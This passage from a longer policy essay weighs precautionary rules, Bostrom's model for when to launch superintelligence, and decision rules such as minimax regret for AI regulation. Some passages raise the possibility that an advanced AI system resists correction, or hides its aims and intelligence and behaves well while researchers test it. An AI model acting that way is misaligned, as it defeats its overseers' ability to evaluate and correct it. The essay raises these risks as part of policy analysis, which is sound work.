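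In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024) revived the charge with weaker assumptions. Stewart allows for people who cannot compare all probabilities or rank all options, and still derives contradictions. One follows from only two conditions. The first is that people reject whichever of two options is more likely to be fatal, and treat both as acceptable if the risks are equal. The second is that an option improves when a better outcome becomes more likely and a worse one less likely.

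Suppose two AI projects each have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. One has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 39 percent chance of one worth 80, and the other reverses these two chances. Under the first condition both projects are acceptable, but under the second only the better one is. An easy way to avoid this conflict is to let ordinary benefits decide between equally dangerous options, and Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution may want to do this. This does not work against Stewart's other theorem, but that theorem again relies on a form of the trade-off condition, though one much weaker than Peterson's.

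*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) raises a different problem for supporters of precaution who accept trade-offs. It argues that they must treat some risks as small enough to ignore, and that both ways of doing so cause trouble.

The rules might ignore small differences in risk. Suppose there are a thousand successive AI models, each slightly more useful than the last and each adding 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. A cautious government would prefer each new model to the one before, but it would also prefer the first model to the last, because the small increases add up to a full percentage point, and so its preferences would be circular.

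Alternatively, they might overlook any total risk below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, three AI projects that each carry a risk of 1 in 2,500 are acceptable separately but not together. A regulator could not judge any of them without knowing about the others. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator would have to evaluate, all at once, every policy it will ever consider, which is not feasible.

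Maximin is still consistent, since it avoids Peterson's contradiction by violating the condition about precaution. If two policies could both end in extinction, maximin ranks them equally, even if one is a hundred times as likely to end that way.

Peterson would keep the precautionary principle as a guide to what to believe. As *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains, researchers would prefer false alarms to missed dangers and consider the views of all the experts. A government that followed this principle would take warnings about AI seriously, but would need another rule to choose between slow development and a ban.

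### Far-fetched threats and the plausibility threshold

Manson called the rule that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies precaution the "catastrophe principle". His objection to it, which Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), parallels a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended believing in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. But there might be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The mere possibility of punishment therefore counts against belief as much as for it.

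The same objection applies to precautions. In Manson's example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. Anyone could tell a similar story about a ban on AI.

The obvious remedy is to ignore threats below some threshold of probability, which risk analysts call the de minimis principle. Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can set the threshold well. If it is too low, even a gardener using a little weedkiller counts as a threat to the environment, and if it is too high, the precautionary principle no longer applies where the science is unsettled, which is where its supporters wanted to use it.

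Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, takes a position between these extremes by applying two tests in a fixed order. People first ask whether there are good grounds to take a threat seriously. Only if there are does a worse catastrophe justify acting on weaker evidence. The fear that 5G telephone networks will cause enormous harm to health fails the first test because it has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant. Price's sliding test sets no minimum standard of evidence, so if it is taken literally, any fantasy that was terrible enough would pass.

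Deciding what the floor should be is harder. *Against the De Minimis Principle* discusses several proposals that Peterson rejected. One is to ignore risks no greater than those that occur naturally. But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and some risks, clearly including uncontrollable AI, have no natural counterpart. Another proposal is to ignore a risk if scientists could never establish afterwards whether the harm had happened. Since no scientists would survive human extinction, this rule would tell us to ignore the risk of it, which is absurd.

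The simplest threshold is a fixed probability below which a risk can be ignored. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, mention food additives with a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of causing cancer as an example of a risk regulators should ignore. But a company could evade any fixed threshold by dividing a dangerous project into small steps and presenting each one separately. The threshold therefore has to apply to a whole programme of AI development, not to each release.

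People can also be unsure whether the estimate is right. Suppose analysts put the chance that a substance causes cancer at 1 in a billion, but their analysis has only a 1 percent chance of being correct. Carter and Peterson think this creates a dilemma. If we multiply the two figures, we get 1 in 100 billion, so the less we trust the analysis, the safer the substance looks. If we keep the figures separate and set a threshold for each, a tiny change in one can matter more than a huge change in the other.

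Hopster answers that multiplying is correct as long as we hold the outcome fixed and it is already the worst that could realistically happen. On this view, we want to be more careful because we think something even worse might happen.

That doesn't fully solve the problem, because multiplying the two figures leaves out the 99 percent chance that the analysis is wrong. If the substance would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing cancer, the overall chance is also about 1 in 1,000:

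0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00099

Distrust of a reassuring estimate then makes the risk larger, as it should.

The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a government is 90 percent confident that a sceptic is right to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and 10 percent confident that concerned experts are right to put it at 20 percent. Its overall estimate is about 2 percent. The government could treat the threat as negligible only if it were almost certain that the concerned experts were wrong.

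This reasoning could also revive the fear of 5G, since anyone who gave that fear a 1 percent chance of being right would have to take it seriously. Confidence in an alarming theory therefore has to depend on evidence, not just on how many people believe it. The worry about advanced AI is better supported than the one about 5G, because many specialists take the danger seriously and can describe how it might arise. Developers cannot fully check what a system is aiming at, and a capable enough system might resist correction.

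### Vaccines, electricity and ordinary software

A repaired rule should restrict advanced AI, if it restricts anything, without also condemning technologies that people have good reason to keep.

Vaccines can injure some people who take them, but trials give reasonable estimates of how often, and there is no credible account of how a tested vaccine could lead to extinction. The realistic worst case of refusing vaccines is the epidemic they would have prevented. So a rule with a plausibility threshold does not forbid vaccines, and someone who applied it to a ban on them would find the ban more dangerous.

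Electricity kills people through shocks and fires, but societies recover from such accidents. It also led to computers, and so to AI, but nobody in 1880 had evidence that it would, so the threshold would have allowed it. A rule that requires some evidence of danger will miss some real dangers, as this one would have missed chlorofluorocarbons before anyone understood their effect on the ozone layer.

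Ordinary software is a harder case because AI is software too. A fault in a hospital's computers can kill patients, but nobody has grounds to fear that a payroll program will take control of the world. There is no sharp boundary between a payroll program and superintelligence. Limits on the computation used in training set a rough boundary, but they may prohibit too much. The limit Scher and colleagues propose would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which has been public for almost two years without causing a catastrophe.

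A threshold can separate advanced AI from vaccines, electricity and most software. It would also rightly cover nuclear weapons and experiments that make viruses deadlier.

A ban is harder to justify under Steel's consistency test than safety conditions are, because it might leave people without AI that could have stopped a pandemic. Regulators have evidence that an engineered pandemic is a real possibility. It is less certain that advanced AI would help stop one, because AI could also help someone design the virus. If there were better evidence that AI would protect people, the ban could fail the standard that its supporters apply to fast development. Scher and colleagues allow an exception for medical AI, which would reduce the problem.

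Proportionality also favours safety conditions, provided they work. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm and repairing it afterwards. Nothing can repair extinction, but the other precautions are all possible for AI. However, they point out that people cannot tell which precaution is most effective unless they understand how the harm would come about, and precautionary principles are meant for cases where they don't. This is a serious argument for a ban, because developers do not know which tests would guarantee that a superintelligent system stays under control, whereas not building one avoids the danger without that knowledge. But a ban still depends on political knowledge, because it fails if some country secretly ignores it.

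### What the repairs leave of maximin

The plausibility threshold requires a judgement about likelihood, and proportionality requires one about costs. Maximin was supposed to do without both.

A threshold alone changes maximin very little, because every threat above it still counts in full. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of uncontrollable AI is slightly higher. In the original table of AI policies, maximin favours a ban. If researchers reduce the chance to slightly below 1 in 1,000, maximin ignores the bad state and favours fast development. A tiny change in the evidence moves policy from one extreme to the other, and maximin never favours slow conditional development.

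Hopster defends the threshold as a reasonable, even if vague, boundary between evidence that justifies precaution and evidence that doesn't. This defense may be good enough when the precaution requires little sacrifice, but it is much less convincing when the choice is between banning a technology and developing it as fast as possible.

Proportionality removes the jump, because the precaution becomes stricter as the threat becomes more plausible or more severe. Critics then object that the precautionary principle has become a muddled version of cost-benefit analysis. Hopster answers that cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities that are sometimes unavailable. Analysts must then either leave the catastrophe out, which ignores the most important outcome, or insert a best guess, which gives a false impression of precision. A precautionary principle lets governments act on a realistic threat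 without doing either.

That is a useful role, but it does not require maximin. A government can act without waiting for exact probabilities and still choose a precaution less strict than a ban. In the original table, maximin differed from milder forms of caution mainly by choosing the ban over slow conditional development, however large the losses from the ban and however small the danger. Once governments consider those losses and the likelihood of catastrophe, they can no longer justify that choice by the worst outcomes alone. Supporters of a ban would have to show that safety conditions cannot keep advanced AI under control, and that a ban can keep others from building it.

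## What delay costs people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could save some of them, more people would die if it were delayed, and anyone arguing for restraint has to show that the delay is justified despite those deaths.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people should wait for superintelligence if they count only the interests of those who already exist. On this person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills people now alive, not because it prevents later generations from living. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, so its implications are worth knowing. He had planned a second analysis covering future generations, but warned that it "might never get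 done".

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, as critics sometimes do. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it adds many healthy years. The patient might reasonably accept a high risk, or wait a while if a better surgeon is on the way. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, because without some medical breakthrough we will all die within decades.

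His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for good. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, which works out at an average of roughly 1,400 more years of life. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

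(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1%

Bostrom says this shows only that average life expectancy would rise despite a 97 percent risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. He says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The expert panel's 2026 forecast for American life expectancy was much closer to the 20-year case, even with rapid AI progress. The panel may have been too cautious, but anyone who relies on the 97 percent figure has to explain why people would live so much longer than these experts expect.

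### How long to wait

In practice, people could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Waiting has a cost because some people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- t* is the delay, in years, that gives people now alive the longest expected life;
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
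- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability (if the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g));
- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 0.025;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. Then r is about 0.105, and

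t* ≈ (1/0.105) × ln[0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243] ≈ 9.4 years

By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, and launching is the best choice in the model. At the start, waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch. When the risk is 19 percent, another year lowers it by only about 2 points, while about 2 percent of people die who would otherwise have lived for centuries. After that, waiting loses more years of life than it saves.

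The same assumptions give the expected remaining life for other delays.

| Policy | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 50% | 700 years |
| Wait 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| Wait 20 years | 6% | 813 years |
| Wait 50 years | 0.3% | 429 years |
| Never launch | No launch | 40 years |

A permanent ban does very badly, but any delay of up to about 28 years is better than launching at once. In this example, launching nine years too early reduces life expectancy more than twice as much as launching ten years too late.

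The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 percent means 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. The error arises because the model gives everyone the same yearly risk of dying, when most people are young enough that their risk is still low. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the formula gives a best delay of nearly 20 years. The people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so a more realistic answer lies between 9.4 and 20 years.

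The best delay also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at even odds of extinction, because waiting achieves so little. Supporters of a ban draw the opposite conclusion from the same pessimism about safety research. Unless the risk is extremely high, they can defend that conclusion only by rejecting the model's assumption that a long enough life for people who survive makes up for the risk that everyone dies.

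### Discounting, risk aversion and quality of life

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows what happens to the same example, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
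| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. The delay is shorter if life after launch is better, because people lose more by waiting.

The last row allows for a common form of risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. They value the years they already expect more than an equal number added at the end. Bostrom represents this preference with a curve based on studies of how people value longer life, and using the curve adds less than two years to the delay.

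These changes are modest because the risk falls quickly while people wait. Discounting makes far more difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years and one of 40 is worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The higher figure depends on counting a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year.

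### A late pause and safety tests

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year for the five years before developers complete the system. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the following year, before progress slows again. The best policy in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after completion, which nearly halves the remaining risk. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause for a risk that starts at 50 percent ranges from under four months to about four years.

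He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should develop the technology quickly, then pause before deploying it fully. If developers in this scenario could skip the five-year wait, the best choice under the model would be to skip it and keep the 1.3-year pause. The risk at launch would then be about 26 percent instead of 20, but the benefits would arrive five years sooner.

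This advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, and nobody knows whether it would happen. A superintelligent system might recognise that researchers were studying it and behave well until its release. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a system with bad aims might hide both its aims and its intelligence. He was replying to Amodei, who had said that everyone in the industry would know if such powerful AI existed. If Häggström is right, a late pause could reassure researchers without making anyone much safer.

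Another version of the model adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the finished system is, and starts by treating seven levels of risk as equally likely, from a 1 percent chance of catastrophe to a 99 percent chance. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time. Researchers repeat the test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

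Testing lengthens the average pause in the scenario above from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The tests are weak because a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They can identify terrible systems but can't establish that a system is safe enough for most people to be comfortable with it.

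People alive now would lose less by waiting if medicine progressed without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that new treatments will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then wait 50 years for superintelligence, with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. This favours restraint that lets medical research continue, as the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues does through its exception for medical AI.

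### How a pause could backfire

The model assumes that someone can simply choose the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause, or even a campaign for one, might do harm that the formula leaves out.

Some of the dangers are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, later warnings may lose credibility. A bitter campaign could drive some activists to violence and lead AI companies to unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers.

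Development might also continue elsewhere. Companies could move to countries with weaker rules, or governments could exempt military projects, which are more secretive and more focused on destructive uses. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Treating AI as important enough to need a treaty might also intensify competition between countries.

Other harms could come from the rules or from the delay. Companies might spend time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Governments might build surveillance systems to enforce the pause and keep them for other purposes. A recession could make people more hostile to each other. The world would be exposed for longer to dangerous uses of existing AI, and to other threats that better AI might reduce. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended.

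Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, another short delay may seem sensible, especially if the people in charge are neither old nor ill.

One reader objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail. An effective pause would cover chips and algorithms, for example, so there would be no sudden jump afterwards. That is true, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely the policy is to fail. Even a pause that worked perfectly could also lead to surveillance and recession.

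The dangers of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is only a few months, so a pause by the leader alone probably couldn't last even the 1.3 years that is optimal in his model. Pausing for longer than the lead would require competitors to cooperate or governments to intervene. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

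### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Supporters of restraint appeal to the interests of whichever generation fares worst. Bostrom argues that, among people now alive, concern for the worst off favours speed. He relies on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which does not give the worst off absolute priority.

Old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. A policy that gives these groups' interests extra weight should therefore delay the launch less than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

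The formula shows how much people's interests can differ. The table again uses a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, and varies only how long a person can expect to live without superintelligence.

| Remaining life expectancy | Best delay for that person | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | 50% |
| 10 years | About 4 months | 48% |
| 20 years | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
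| 60 years | 12.7 years | 13% |

The real conflict over when to launch is probably sharper. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so a launch this year would not make the coming year any safer for them. They could wait decades at little risk, but someone with terminal cancer may die during even a short delay.

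Poor people have, on average, less time to wait than rich people. A newborn in one of the richest countries can expect to live over 25 years longer than one in one of the poorest. The gap narrows if we compare the years that people of all ages have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it does not close.

According to the table, giving absolute priority to the people with the least time left would mean launching immediately at a 50 percent risk of extinction. So priority for the worst-off people alive today can conflict with priority for the worst-off generation, even though both apply the same principle.

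However, Bostrom's argument uses expected lifespans, which someone who applies maximin to uncertain outcomes can't accept. For a patient with five years left, the worst result of an immediate launch is death today, while the worst result of waiting might be death tomorrow, which is slightly better. The argument for speed therefore works only for someone who gives priority to the worst-off people but is willing to gamble on their behalf.

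The prioritarian argument also assumes that the worst off would get the treatments. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that rich people or rich countries might keep them for themselves. Suppose that only a tenth of the world's population gained access and everyone else still had 40 years left. After a successful launch, people would have an average of 176 years left, so launching immediately would still raise the average if the risk of extinction were below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years. If the poor were among them, priority for the worst off would count against launching. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit out of his paper, but the prioritarian argument depends on whether the worst off would.

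The people with the strongest claim to a fast launch are also the most likely to die before its benefits reach them. A person with five years left gains nothing from a launch today if the treatment takes six years to arrive. The model assumes that death rates drop at the moment of launch, but Bostrom notes that new medicines normally need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world. He makes this point about AI that falls just short of superintelligence, and superintelligence might shorten the process.

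### Four ways to rank people by lifespan

Whether the old or the young are worse off depends on how we count years of life. Bostrom considers four measures.

| What counts | Who is worse off | Effect of priority on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | Old and sick people | Shorter |
| Years already lived | Young people | Longer |
| Total length of life | In rich countries, mostly older people | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
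| Reaching about 70, the "full cup" | People who may die before 70 | Longer |

Counting the years people have left gives priority to those who most need a fast launch, while counting the years they have already lived gives priority to the young. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a treatment would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because the 20-year-old has already lived longer, when both would otherwise die at 30.

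Comparing people by total length of life treats these patients equally. In rich countries, it tends to give priority to older people, because a child today can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. People around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, but people of 100 have already lived longer than most newborns will. In poor countries the pattern is harder to work out, because many children die in infancy.

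But Bostrom calculates total lifespans for a world without superintelligence. If a launch kills everyone, the 10-year-old has had 10 years of life and the 80-year-old has had 80, so the child is much worse off. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out should give great weight to that result, and so has a reason to wait that Bostrom's ranking does not reflect. The earlier question of whether to compare expected or actual welfare between generations also applies to people of different ages.

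On the full-cup view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. This removes much of the benefit of a successful launch and gives priority to the young, who have the most to lose. For a 10-year-old who is certain to reach 70 without superintelligence, no risk is worth taking if years after 70 count for nothing and life gets no better. If life becomes twice as good, launching immediately is better than never launching as long as the risk is below 50 percent, a threshold far lower than 97 percent.

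Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. A 90-year-old restored to health and living among healthy friends might have as much to look forward to as anyone. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

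The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health, but it doesn't settle what policy would be fair. Someone can agree that an 85-year-old would benefit enormously from another century and still think it wrong to risk a child's first 70 years to provide it. That judgement is about the strength of people's claims, not how much old people enjoy life. It is closer to the "fair innings" view in bioethics, that everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan before anyone gets extra years. Bostrom mentions this view but directs his argument at the full-cup version.

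Family ties don't clearly change the result. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out, with a slight shift towards delay if old people's wishes get extra weight.

### Consent and the three percent

Häggström objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and would think it absurd to ask. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, makes a similar point with the surgery analogy. Patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, but here a planner seems to decide for everyone.

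Bostrom answered that the analysis can inform a decision without determining who should make it, just as a surgeon can calculate a patient's chances and still leave the choice to the patient. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he would not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Under a majority rule, the old and sick could argue for speed but could not impose the risk on everybody else.

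Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed while leaving himself able to answer objections easily by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state his assumptions clearly, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers may remember that more easily than his caveats.

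Another criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in his model could instead represent the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader concluded that the model would equally justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is right, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40.

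Bostrom replied that the model measures only average life expectancy and omits, among other things, how fairly people share the gains. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that in the reader's version some people die while others benefit. These differences are real, though launching a system that will probably kill everyone is hard to describe as merely allowing progress. His reply also does not refute the reader's best point, which is that if 3 percent of people lived, they could have children and rebuild, while nobody could after extinction. Anyone who values that chance to rebuild should think a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is in one important way worse than the certain killing of 97 percent, which almost everyone would condemn.

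In the worked example, launching at the model's optimal risk of 19 percent means an expected loss of about 1.5 billion of the eight billion people now alive. A defender can say that the other 6.5 billion would gain enormously, and that many people would have died during a longer wait. But that gain depends on the assumption that a successful launch would give people an average of 1,400 years. If the average were 60 years instead, the optimal wait would be about 19 years and the risk at launch only 6 percent.

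### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom is well known for the opposite advice, which he gave in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity spread through our supercluster of galaxies, at least 10²³ people could be alive at once, so every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the available time, while extinction would lose all of it. If the available time is a billion years, a 1 percent chance of extinction loses as much time in expectation as a delay of 10 million years.

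*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* calls this essay the intellectual foundation of the view that extinction risk makes AI unlike other policy issues. In the 2026 model, by contrast, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies only about six months of delay at the launch point recommended in the worked example.

The difference comes from whose interests count. Bostrom still sees the same danger, as Häggström acknowledges. If possible future people count, the total loss from delay is small, because those who live after it can replace those who would have lived sooner. But anyone who dies during the delay misses the benefits, and later births don't make up for that loss if only existing people count.

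In the 2003 essay, Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, provided there was a reasonable chance that people then alive could survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. Without that chance, each of them would lose about 40 years of life if humanity went extinct, which he called a large disaster but comparable to others such as poverty and disease. The 2026 paper develops the point about speed in detail and assumes that superintelligence would provide the longer lives.

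A purely person-affecting view also implies that painless extinction would be unobjectionable once everyone now alive has died, which few people would accept. It is incompatible with Rawls's duty to pass on just institutions to the next generation. But one can reject it without accepting that the interests of 10²³ possible people outweigh everything else, and giving later generations a little weight is enough to change the model's recommendation.

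A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for people now alive is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of another 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of 11 years. The longer delay reduces the risk of extinction from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

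## Rules between maximin and expected value

In the invented table of AI policies, maximin selects a ban however unlikely uncontrollable AI is. Expected value can't select a policy without a probability of uncontrollable AI, or at least a range. Several rules in between keep some of maximin's caution but also account for what people lose by being cautious.

All of these rules allow the chooser to first drop any option that another option matches in every state and beats in at least one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus on this step but no agreed best way to choose among the remaining options. It quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting". The step removes none of the three AI policies, because each does better than each of the others in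 one state and worse in the other state.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in some state and the most that any available option would have yielded there. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minₐ maxₛ [max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

If AI proves controllable, fast development scores best, at 90. If it proves uncontrollable, the ban scores best, at 45. Subtracting each score from the best in its column gives the regrets.

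| Option | Regret if controllable | Regret if uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Slow conditional development | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Ban | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret favors slow development. Maximin depends only on the 45 points that a ban guarantees, while minimax regret also takes into account the 40 points that a ban would lose if AI turned out to be controllable. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse the two rules, but the rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. Climate economists already use minimax regret where they cannot settle on probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of their models, calls it the less conservative of the two rules.

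It also works well for disasters that no policy can influence. If a pandemic would be equally bad under all three policies, each has a regret of 0 in that state, so the pandemic doesn't affect the choice. Bostrom's joke about partying no longer applies either. If the world ends next year, stopping all work to party beats the AI policies by one point, so they have a regret of 1. But if the world survives and AI is controllable, stopping all work has a regret of 80.

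A chooser can also apply maximin or minimax regret to a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of uncontrollable AI lies somewhere between 5 and 60 percent. The lowest expected values in that range are 36 for fast development, 44 for slow development and 47 for the ban, so maximin favours the ban. The largest regrets, measured in expected value, are 11 for fast development, 8.5 for slow development and about 36 for the ban, so minimax regret favours slow development.

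Minimax regret favors slow development, the moderate result that supporters of safety conditions want, only because slow development has a survivable worst outcome. If slow development could also end in extinction, its score in the bad state would fall from 20 to 0 and its largest regret would rise to 45. The ban, whose largest regret is 40, would then win. The ban wins whenever slow development scores below 5 in the bad state, whether the chance of that state is one in three or one in a billion, because minimax regret ignores probability just as maximin does.

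The choice between two options can also depend on whether a third is on the list. Suppose slow development scores 10 in the bad state, and legislators have already ruled out fast development. The largest regret is 35 for slow development and 30 for the ban, so they choose the ban. If someone puts fast development back on the list, the ban's largest regret rises to 40, because fast development would have scored 90 in the good state. The legislators now choose slow development. They reject fast development either way, so it is hard to see why listing it should change their choice between the other two. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing policies that nobody intends to adopt.

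### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. If w is the weight on the worst, the score is

H(a) = w × (worst outcome of a) + (1 − w) × (best outcome of a)

At w = 1 this is maximin, and at w = 0 it is maximax, the rule Picchio used to defend saving. For the three AI policies, the scores equal the expected values in the original table with w in place of p, because uncontrollable AI is the worst state for every policy. So fast development scores highest when w is below 1/3, slow development when w is between 1/3 and 6/11, and the ban when w is above 6/11.

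Unlike a probability, w describes an attitude and does not change with evidence. If research cut the chance of uncontrollable AI from 30 percent to one in a million, someone with a w of 0.6 would still choose the ban. The resemblance to a probability also disappears when policies have their worst outcomes in different states. In the earlier table with a pandemic that AI might help to stop, slow development had a worst outcome of 10 and a best of 80, against 0 and 50 for the ban, so slow development beats the ban at any w.

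People can find their own w by imagining a gamble with unknown odds. Someone who values 60 points for certain as much as a gamble that yields either 0 or 100 has a w of 0.4. But a government has to choose one w for everybody, and citizens with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 want opposite policies.

Hurwicz's rule also ignores every state except a policy's best and worst. Suppose there are a hundred possible states. One policy scores 90 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, and another scores 0 in 99 and 90 in the last. The rule ranks them equally, though even someone with no idea of the probabilities could reasonably prefer the first.

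### A guaranteed floor

Peterson's early proposal was a floor rule, under which the chooser first rejects any option whose outcome might fall below some level. A floor of 15 excludes only fast development, as the earlier floor of 10 did. A floor of 40 leaves only the ban, and a floor of 50 excludes every option.

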